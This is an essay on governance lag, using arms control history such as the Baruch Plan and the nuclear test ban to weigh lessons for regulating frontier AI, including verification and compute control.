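# Governance Lag in History: What Arms Control, Pollution Rules and Financial Oversight Suggest for Advanced AI

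## What governance lag is and how a historical comparison can be used

Governance lag is the time between when an activity becomes seriously harmful or risky to other people and when an enforced rule limits it. Sociologists, economists and lawyers have studied such delays for about a century, in cases ranging from factory machinery to nuclear weapons. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently returned to this history. They are concerned about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the companies that build these models profit from them, while much of any serious harm would fall on outsiders who had no say. Whether the earlier delays hold lessons for AI depends on what caused them.

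Five dates divide a long delay into parts, which can have different causes. *Activity at scale* begins when the activity is large enough to seriously harm others. The *first credible warning* comes when someone with evidence describes the harm to the public or to people with the power to act. A *triggering event* is an accident, crisis or discovery that makes a rule politically possible. The *first binding rule* is the first law, treaty or regulation whose breach has legal consequences, so a voluntary pledge does not count. *Effective enforcement* begins when inspectors, courts or other parties catch enough breaches that most of those subject to the rule comply.

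The order can vary. A scientist may give the warning before the activity has reached any scale, which gives governments more time to act, though they may not use it. Some rules pass without a triggering event. A treaty can also be in force for decades without anyone checking whether its members comply, in which case the lag has not ended even though the treaty has been signed.

### Why the rule comes late

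Suppose a factory earns its owner $10 million a year, but its fumes do $31 million of damage a year. Of that damage, $1 million falls on the owner's own buildings and workforce and $30 million on the people downwind. The owner gains $9 million a year by running the factory, even if he knows exactly how much damage it does, while everyone together loses $21 million. The $30 million is an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who neither chose it nor are paid for it.

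The English economist Pigou gave this reasoning its classic form in *The Economics of Welfare*. He distinguished the private net product of an investment, which the investor collects, from the social net product, which also counts the investment's effects on everyone else. Self-interested investors seek the highest private return, which serves the nation as a whole only where the two products match. They differ when a service that one person sells to another harms third parties who cannot enforce compensation, and Pigou concluded that some interference with the market could then raise national income. One of his examples was factory smoke, which he called "a heavy uncharged loss on the community" because it damaged buildings and vegetables, in a passage quoted in *Anatomy of Market Failure I*.

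Most economists concluded from Pigou's work that the law should make a polluting factory's owner liable. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, disputed that this was always the best answer. Suppose the pollution costs 3 million people $10 a year each, while the owner gains $9 million from every year without a rule. If the people affected could bargain easily, they would offer the owner between $9 million and $30 million a year to stop, and both sides would gain. But a $10 loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer or giving up an afternoon for a public hearing, while the owner can afford to spend much of the $9 million on experts and lobbyists. Delay can therefore persist long after a credible warning, because only the owner has enough at stake to take part.

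A law's effect also depends on enforcement. If the law charges the factory owner for the full external damage, his profit of 9 becomes a loss of 21, and he closes the factory or cleans it up. But if inspectors catch only one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 90 before the expected penalty outweighs the 9 he earns by ignoring the law. With a modest fine and few inspectors, the factory keeps running as before despite the law.

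A government can at least impose a rule on a factory owner without his consent, but states have no such authority above them. Suppose two states, A and B, each run an activity with the same figures as the factory: a gain of 10, a cost of 1 at home and a cost of 30 to the other state.

| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −30, B gets 9 |
| **A continues** | A gets 9, B gets −30 | A gets −21, B gets −21 |

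If B stops, A gets 9 by continuing and 0 by stopping. If B continues, A gets −21 by continuing and −30 by stopping. Continuing leaves A better off by 9 either way, and B faces the same choice, so both continue and end up at −21, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better knowledge of the harm does not solve it, because the two governments can agree on every number in the table and still both continue.

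Repeating the choice can solve this problem, provided each side can see what the other does. Suppose the governments face the same choice every year, and each values next year's result at a fraction *d* of this year's. Each restrains itself until it discovers the other cheating, then abandons restraint for good. If cheating stays hidden for *k* years, the cheating government gains 9 a year for *k* years and loses 21 a year afterwards. Restraint, worth 0 a year, is at least as good if *d* to the power of *k* is 0.3 or more. With *d* at 0.9, the agreement can survive a detection delay of 11 years; with *d* at 0.7, only three. Inspection matters because it shortens *k*. Governments that expect to fall soon, or that think a short lead will settle the contest, have a low *d*, so inspectors have to detect cheating sooner.

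These figures are invented, and real parties disagree about the actual ones. A government that estimates the cross-border harm at 3 instead of 30 expects to gain 6 when both sides continue, so it has no reason to want a treaty. Evidence about the harm does matter for that government.

### Cultural lag, the dilemma of control and the pacing problem

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn introduced the term *cultural lag* in 1922. He argued that material conditions such as machines, factories and forests tend to change first, while the customs, laws and institutions fitted to the old conditions persist for years afterwards. His main test was the law on industrial accidents. When people worked with hand tools and accidents were few, it was reasonable for an injured worker to sue whoever was at fault. Ogburn estimated that American industry outgrew that arrangement between 1850 and 1870.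 Courts meanwhile let employers escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, that he had been careless, or that a fellow worker had caused the accident.

The remedy was workmen's compensation, which pays workers according to their injury, without a lawsuit. No American state had a general compensation law in force before 1910; courts had struck down early attempts in Maryland and Montana. Forty-two of the 48 states had adopted one by the start of 1922. Ogburn dated the end of the lag to about 1915, which made it roughly half a century long. Applying later accident rates to the earlier workforce, he estimated that about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910. A better law would not have saved all of them, but he thought compensation would have started safety campaigns much sooner by making accidents expensive for employers.

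His explanation of the delay is more useful than his figure for it. The remedy was already known, since Germany had a compensation scheme by 1884. The delay came partly from American state legislatures, many of which met only every second year, for short sessions. More important, workers felt the need for the law, but society as a whole had to pass it, and the groups that would pay saw little in it for themselves. The factory example follows the same pattern, except that the harm there fell on neighbours rather than employees.

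Ogburn admitted that he could date the end of the lag far better than its beginning, because industry had grown gradually and nobody had counted the early accidents. C. Wright Mills, another American sociologist, went further in 1959, objecting that the idea presents judgements about what ought to have happened as statements about a sequence in time. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* attributes the idea's survival to this mixture, which let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing to measure something. The objection also applies to governance lag. Anyone who says that a lag began in a given year is judging that the harm was by then serious enough to call for a rule. Splitting the delay into five dates does not remove that judgement, but it confines most of it to the first date, which a reader can dispute without rejecting the others.

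David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". This is the Collingridge dilemma, and Genus and Stirling quote and reassess his account of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology can still be changed, but its effects show only after people have deployed it, scaled it up and built economic and social arrangements around it.

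To manage the dilemma, Collingridge recommended making reversible decisions, keeping several technical options open, and choosing designs that still perform well when mistakes are made. A system of many small units is easier to correct than one with a few large, expensive units. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with these arguments. The dilemma also cannot fully explain governance lag, because ignorance accounts for delay only while people are ignorant. In several of the best-documented cases, including leaded petrol, regulation came late despite early warnings.

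A third account concerns speed. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) gave the name "pacing problem" to the widening gap between technologies that develop ever faster and legal institutions that, on their evidence, have become slower. This leaves some fields with obsolete rules and others with none. One of their examples is the American law on ozone pollution. Congress tied its clean-up requirements to a particular ozone standard without allowing for changes, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the old requirements literally would have been absurd. Their volume also describes lock-in, the stage at which other systems depend on a technology so heavily that changing it is difficult or impossible.

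Marchant and colleagues propose ways to plan for rules going out of date: clauses that make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, compulsory periodic reviews, faster rule-making, and broad principles in place of detailed prescriptions. These would help most in the later part of a lag, when a rule exists but no longer fits. They would have helped Ogburn's injured workmen less, because even a legislature that met every other year had ample time to act between 1870 and 1910, and a working foreign model for most of that period. Where those who profit from an activity can block a rule, quicker procedures may not bring it about any sooner.

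### What an analogy can and cannot prove

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, told the United States Senate that the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations system's nuclear inspectorate, was a precedent for regulating technology. The argument in such comparisons is that a new activity shares certain features with an earlier one, so we may expect, or at least hope for, the same outcome. This is sound only if those features produced the earlier outcome, and a single historical case rarely settles whether they did.

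A single case can be enough to refute a general claim. For example, one treaty under which states admit foreign inspectors refutes the claim that states never will. But one success cannot establish how often such treaties succeed, or that the next one would.

AI researchers have drawn on nuclear history more than on most precedents. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that do so in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles and reports, and added works from their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear technology, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and arguments for extending existing law to cover particular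 uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

The 43 works fall into four problem areas. One group studies the first years of nuclear technology, when scientists and statesmen tried to control a technology whose effects they could only guess at. Another covers international security, including deterrence and the dynamics of technology races. A large group concerns international institutions and agreements. In this group, the IAEA is the favourite model, and verification (checking whether parties keep an agreement) is the recurring difficulty. The newest group looks at domestic safety regulation and draws on nuclear power, often alongside aviation, pharmaceuticals or finance. The favoured precedents have also shifted from the 1940s towards later treaties and inspection systems, and Hatz suspects that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

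Critics of these comparisons usually point to the differences. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is general-purpose software that private firms develop. Hatz's central finding is that much of the literature uses nuclear history in ways that do not depend on the two being alike. One use is as a source of concepts. For instance, "mutual assured AI malfunction" adapts the logic of nuclear deterrence to rivals who could each sabotage the other's most advanced AI projects. Another is as a source of warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord noted that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, despite its security, and he used this to argue against putting off AI safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals behind. Nuclear history also widens the range of options that people will discuss in public, because serious officials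 in the 1940s proposed international control of atomic energy, which gives a comparably bold plan for AI a precedent. Differences between the two technologies can also provide warnings, as when a researcher works out why a method that succeeded with uranium would fail with software.

This defence of the analogy is fair but limited. Many of the 43 works sharply criticise particular proposals, such as an "IAEA for AI", but a work that examined the nuclear record and found no advice in it would have had trouble meeting Hatz's criteria. Her review shows what researchers use the comparison for, but not how often it has misled them. A concept or a bold option can be useful to discuss even if adopting it would be a mistake.

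Hatz also reports limits that the researchers acknowledge. Historical counterfactuals can't be tested, because nobody can rerun the 1940s with a different American proposal and see whether the Soviet Union accepts it. Nuclear weapons arrived only once, so any pattern drawn from their arrival rests on a sample of one. The surviving record may also be biased.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich concludes that history offers lessons but no blueprints, and she cautions that the history people bring to the comparison is often too tidy. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought the spread of nuclear weapons was unstoppable, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build. She therefore considers it too simple to say, as people often do, that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread. She also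 disputes the common claim that peaceful and dangerous uses are easy to tell apart in the nuclear field but hard to tell apart in AI, since most nuclear proliferation crises centered on disagreement about where that line lay. Governments adopted the instruments they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

A historical comparison can specify the conditions under which it would apply to AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, does this for nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. A broad international structure like that for nuclear technology may suit AI that threatens serious and widespread harm, requires large resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. AI that poses minimal risks could be governed loosely, much as the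 Internet is. If many people can easily obtain dangerous systems, genetic engineering may be the better model. Vermeer advises caution about copying the governance of encryption. The choice of precedent therefore depends on facts about AI, which may change.

### Why these eight cases

Three of the cases come from arms control: the failed plan of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy, the nuclear test ban, and nuclear safeguards compared with the Biological Weapons Convention. Two come from environmental regulation, leaded petrol and the protection of the ozone layer. The three from finance are securities markets, bank capital rules, and the derivatives and credit ratings that preceded the crash of 2008. In all eight, states, firms or banks gained from an activity whose harm fell largely on others, and the records are good enough to date the warning separately from the rule.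 The outcomes range from plain failure to something close to full success. Two of the cases also include a similar case that turned out differently. One compares a weapons treaty that has inspectors with one that doesn't, and the other compares the ozone agreement with those on climate. These pairs are about as close to a controlled comparison as this kind of history gets. The three fields also differ in who can impose a rule. A legislature can bind a petrol company, but nobody can bind a great power, and a bank can sometimes move its business to wherever the rule is weakest.

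The eight cases are famous ones rather than a random sample. Historians write about dangers that ended in a crisis or a celebrated treaty, so triggering events are probably more common among these cases than among harmful activities in general. Hazards that an official dealt with quietly in the first year have left little literature. An average lag calculated from the eight would therefore mean very little. The set also leaves out false alarms. Because all eight activities proved dangerous, the people who gave early warnings almost inevitably look wise, and a regulator cannot learn from these cases how far to trust the next warning.

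## The Baruch Plan: the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control, 1944 to 1949

The first credible warning about the atomic bomb came about a year before the first test. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and the American president, Franklin Roosevelt, in August. He urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about their bomb project and to open talks on international control, because he expected an arms race after the war. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, he asked for a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security", but did not explain how control would work. He achieved little, according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing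 atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr believed he had impressed Roosevelt, who mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk.

In September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up with the United States on atomic weapons within four years. Little official planning followed, because few people knew about the bomb project and those who did were busy with the war and the postwar settlement. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 was the triggering event. Scientists formed groups to campaign for international control, and in November the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on the new weapons. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946. The American government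 then needed a plan to present to the commission.

### A monopoly that would make cheating visible

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a large federal power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, did most of the drafting. In about seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They first considered the obvious scheme, in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check, and unanimously concluded that it would fail.

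Inspection was difficult partly because making fuel for power and making explosive for bombs share many of the same steps, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the product. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They would also have to know as much as the plant's operators, yet few able scientists would want a career spent auditing others and looking for bad faith. Workers and governments would resent the intrusion. But the consultants' main objection was that inspection would leave the rivalry between nations in place. As long as countries could run plants that were easy to convert to making bombs, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a motive to start its own secret programme.

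The consultants proposed to take away every nation's legal right to do the dangerous work. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the plants and reactors that could produce material for bombs. Inspectors would no longer have to judge a nation's intentions, because only the Authority could mine uranium and any national mine would be a breach. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of such a mine a "red light". A national reactor that made plutonium would be a breach for the same reason. Either would warn other governments while they still had time to respond.

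The plan depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful for weapons only to someone who already has uranium. Rich deposits of both occur only in special geological conditions, which limited the area the Authority would have had to watch. The Authority would also have done its own research, including research on explosives, because it could not look for types of factory it did not know about.

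The Authority would have little more than a token guard, so any host country could seize the plants on its territory. The consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if a government seized the ones within its borders, its rivals would hold similar ones.

The scheme had two weak points. The first was "denaturing", which the consultants relied on partly to leave nations some nuclear power of their own. It meant mixing reactor fuel with another isotope so that it could not readily be used in a bomb. They conceded that a state might reverse this with a large effort. The government published the report on 28 March 1946. By 9 April, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), public questions about denaturing had led General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, to convene a group of its scientists to review the idea.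 Denaturing turned out not to work as hoped. The second weak point was the difficulty of finding hidden sites. Under an international monopoly, any national mine would be a clear violation, but someone would still have to discover it. For suspected sites, the consultants could only sketch a procedure for requesting access, and they admitted that it raised many unanswered questions.

### What Baruch added

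President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the American plan, and gave him the power to change it. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His largest addition was punishment for violations. The consultants had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate penalties, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the two plans. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for five offences, ranging from illegal possession of a bomb to interference with the Authority's work.

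He also wanted to remove the veto, which let any of the five great powers block a penalty under the United Nations Charter. Baruch argued that a state might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that this left no time for a long debate. Delegates applauded the speech, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic".

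Acheson and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought the veto was irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they judged necessary, including going to war, however the Security Council voted. This seems right, since a vote would not have made it any safer to punish the Soviet Union. But Baruch had emphasized the veto so much in public that he could hardly compromise on it. The veto also mattered to the Soviet government, because the United States and its allies dominated the Security Council.

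Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a different plan. All parties would renounce atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own law. A committee under the Security Council would oversee compliance, and the veto would stay. Historians believe that Moscow proposed the plan as propaganda and did not expect Washington to accept it.

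### Who disarms first

Both governments had now publicly proposed a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about the order of the steps.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium everywhere, including in the Soviet Union. The United States can go on making bombs. | A treaty bans atomic bombs. |
| **Next** | The Authority takes over mines and plants in stages. The United States still has its bombs. | Within three months the United States destroys its bombs. |
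| **Afterwards** | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and hands over its know-how. | A committee checks compliance, subject to the veto. Mines and plants stay in national hands. |
| **If the process breaks down halfway** | The United States has bombs and knows where the Soviet uranium is. | The United States has no bombs and cannot be sure that the Soviet Union isn't building one. |

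Explaining the Soviet position to Truman in July 1946, Wallace wrote that the Soviet Union had "only two cards", American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States was asking the Soviet Union to disclose both before deciding whether to continue. The Soviet Union could not take that information back, whereas the United States could stop before the last step and lose little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

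They list the early survey among the features of Baruch's plan, but the problem predated him. Barnard and colleagues had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job. They also assured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the effort collapsed during the transition. The report was public, so Soviet officials could read that assurance too. In its first detailed attack on Baruch's plan, *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States could keep making bombs for most of the process.

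The order of steps the Soviet Union proposed would have left the United States exposed instead. American conventional forces were demobilising quickly, and Washington saw the bomb as its main means of deterring a Soviet invasion of Europe. The United States would have had to give up its bombs within three months, while the Soviet Union did not yet have any. The American order also carried some risk for the United States. Acheson's committee estimated that the disclosures needed just to discuss the plan could shorten a rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

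American officials had argued among themselves about the stages since Bush first proposed them in November 1945. A State Department draft the next month would have let a later stage begin before an earlier one was complete. When Secretary of State James Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow, Truman was upset and Byrnes had to restore them. Barnard and colleagues left most of the order of the stages to negotiators. They reasoned that the order might determine whether nations accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked. Smaller steps might have reduced what each side risked at any one time. The deeper problem would have remained, because inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb.

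On 31 December 1946, ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Token debate continued into 1948. No binding rule limited either country's programme. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946 and more than 100 in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

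### Why it failed

The evidence about Stalin is the strongest reason to doubt that any plan could have succeeded. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb, did not appear to fear an arms race, and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up a bomb of his own. That is a late recollection, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one. But the Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* are consistent with his account. They show Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, following the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable.

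Others put more weight on the American terms. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch may have changed the plan because he wanted to get credit for it, protect the United States if the Soviet Union cheated, and keep private companies in the industry. The historian Shane Maddock, whose alternative view they cite, considers the plan an "obvious propaganda ploy". Either way, Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a less favourable one because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades.

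Secrecy contributed to that confidence. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he was trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. He kept that effort secret, so few people could challenge his estimate. The Manhattan Project's secrecy rules had already silenced Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard, who expected a Soviet bomb much sooner. Truman believed Groves. A more accurate estimate would have made the American monopoly look less valuable and a treaty more attractive, but it might also have made war more likely. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible news of Soviet progress could have strengthened their case.

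Domestic politics narrowed American options further. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 reduced support for sharing anything, although historians disagree about how much espionage affected policy towards the Soviet Union. Scientists spent much of that year fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme, which left them less time to examine the international plans. Truman chose Baruch to lead the negotiations largely to satisfy Congress, although Baruch knew little about the subject, and soon regretted the choice.

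Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, and that better policymaking would probably not have changed the outcome. They allow for a few remote alternatives, such as the historian Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Their conclusion is plausible, but nobody tested it by offering the Soviet Union a more balanced plan. The American terms explain why Moscow refused this plan, and Stalin's commitment to a bomb suggests that he would have refused a fairer one. The two governments may therefore not have been in a prisoner's dilemma, because Stalin seems not to have preferred mutual restraint to an arms race, and many American officials thought they could win one.

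### Lessons drawn for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe's first lesson for powerful new technologies is that a crisis can make radical proposals respectable. The record supports this. Within eight months of Hiroshima, the United States government, which had a monopoly on the bomb, had published a plan to hand its facilities to an international body. The plan was far more intrusive than anything in the United Nations Charter. The opportunity was brief, because Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946. Governments were also already building new international institutions after the world war, so the bomb may not have been the only reason such a plan was considered. The crisis made violent proposals respectable too. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, long associated with pacifism, called for the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war as part of a plan for world peace.

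The dispute over order suggests that a rival expecting to catch up soon has little reason to accept a plan that locks in the other side's lead. This case is weak evidence, because the Soviet Union refused such a plan but would probably have refused an even-handed one as well. Other states have accepted a lasting disadvantage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later let five states keep nuclear weapons, and most of the others still joined.

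Applied to AI, the Acheson-Lilienthal design would give one international body the sole right to build the most capable models. A large training run by anyone else would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) questions whether such a monopoly is the right lesson from 1946, and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that states resist giving up sovereignty even when everyone would benefit, so any framework for AI should make giving it up politically easier.

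Zaidi and Dafoe give further reasons to expect a monopoly over AI to be harder to achieve than one over atomic energy. States owned the early nuclear programmes, while private companies develop most AI and already sell it around the world. An extra nuclear weapon adds little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but they see no comparable point at which more capable AI stops being useful, so a leader would have more to lose by stopping. They also judge that the nuclear supply chain is easier to control than AI's without disrupting other industries. The consultants of 1946 could build their scheme around uranium because a bomb-maker had no substitute for it. An AI monopoly would need to control something equally hard to replace. The obvious candidate is compute, the computing power used to train and run models, but ordinary businesses need it too.

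## The nuclear test ban and the problem of inspection, 1954 to 2026

After the Baruch Plan of 1946 failed, the nuclear powers' next serious negotiations were about a smaller step, a ban on testing their weapons. Each government would give up far less than under that plan because it could keep the bombs it had, but it would still need to know whether the others had stopped testing.

### How fallout reached outsiders

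On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Radioactive dust fell on inhabited islands to the east and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. Contaminated tuna reached Japanese markets, and tens of millions of people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

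Fallout also reached people thousands of miles from any test. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, settled on pasture, and cows passed it into their milk. Because it behaves chemically like calcium, children's growing bones and teeth absorbed it. From 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, collected baby teeth from local families to measure how much strontium-90 they contained. The physician Louise Reiss published the first results in *Science* in 1961. Later analyses found roughly 50 times as much strontium-90 in the teeth of children born in 1963 as in those of children born in 1950. Scientists could tell from the teeth that the children had absorbed fallout, but not how many would fall ill, which they had disagreed about throughout the 1950s.

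### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Governments could detect a nuclear test in the open air without inspectors. In 1949, American aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive debris far from the site. The debris from a deep underground test stays in the rock, so in the 1950s other countries had to rely mainly on seismic waves to detect one.

Seismograph records can sometimes show whether an explosion or an earthquake shook the ground. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every station is a push. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, so the first movement is a push at some stations and a pull at others. If the event is weak or distant, background noise can hide the first movement, and analysts may then detect the event without being able to tell what caused it.

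In the summer of 1958 experts from eight countries in the two blocs met in Geneva to design a monitoring system. They proposed about 170 stations on land and ten on ships. They estimated that each year this network would fail to identify between 20 and 100 events at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, and that inspectors would have to visit the sites. Most of what they knew about underground explosions came from a single American test. When the United States carried out more tests that autumn, the new data suggested that the network would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons. American scientists then calculated that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, a technique called decoupling.

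The negotiations turned into bargaining over the number of inspections. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate. Neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

For example, suppose there were 100 doubtful events a year in the Soviet Union and ten of them were secret tests. Inspectors choosing sites at random would have about a 27% chance of visiting at least one of the ten if they were allowed three inspections, and 53% if they were allowed seven. Picking the most suspicious sites would improve their chances. Seismology can help estimate such odds, but governments still have to decide which odds to accept and how much spying by foreign inspectors to tolerate in return.

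### What the treaty of 1963 left out

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted an agreement, and in August 1963 the three governments signed one that avoided the dispute over inspections. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside. Underground tests remained legal, so no inspector had to enter anyone's territory.

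The two superpowers had carried out about 570 tests by the end of 1963, roughly three-quarters of them in the atmosphere. They carried out about 1,180 more from 1964 on, all underground, before the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. France and China did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

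The lag from Castle Bravo to the treaty was a little over nine years. The treaty worked well against fallout, because the three signatories complied and any of them would have noticed a breach. It did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground, which removed most of the harm to outsiders but let them keep developing new weapons.

### Inspectors arrive, and leave

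For the next two decades American and Soviet agreements relied mainly on satellites for verification. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was the first to let each side inspect the other's missile bases and factories. The treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which had the same first stage. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons with a radiation detector, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). But detection did not guarantee compliance. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, failed to persuade it to stop, and left the treaty in 2019.

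New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, well above the numbers Kennedy and Khrushchev had argued over.

Negotiators finished a ban on all nuclear explosions, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in 1996. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) puts its monitoring network at 300 stations. They detect waves in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles, and they picked up all six of North Korea's announced tests. But the treaty takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, and its on-site inspections cannot begin until then. The United States, China and several others have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so politics has kept the treaty from taking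 effect for decades after the technology for checking a ban was ready.

New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and Russia also stopped exchanging data. Both countries said they were still observing the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump did not take up the offer.

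Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Trump called New START a "bad deal", and that Thomas DiNanno, the official in charge of arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense while China was building up its forces. China refused to take part in a wider treaty, and Russia replied that such a treaty should include Britain and France.

The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need for quick talks. In late September its spokesman was still complaining that the talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). In October Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and China's Xi Jinping at a possible meeting in November, as An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát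 vũ khí* (2026) reported. On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO said a treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* suggests that in the meantime the countries verify limits by remote sensing instead of sending inspectors, and that they cooperate to make their forces easier to observe from a distance.

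### Why inspection can make an agreement impossible

In the earlier example of states A and B, quicker detection of cheating made restraint easier to sustain. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that it usually also has a serious drawback, which the example left out. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information than keep the agreement.

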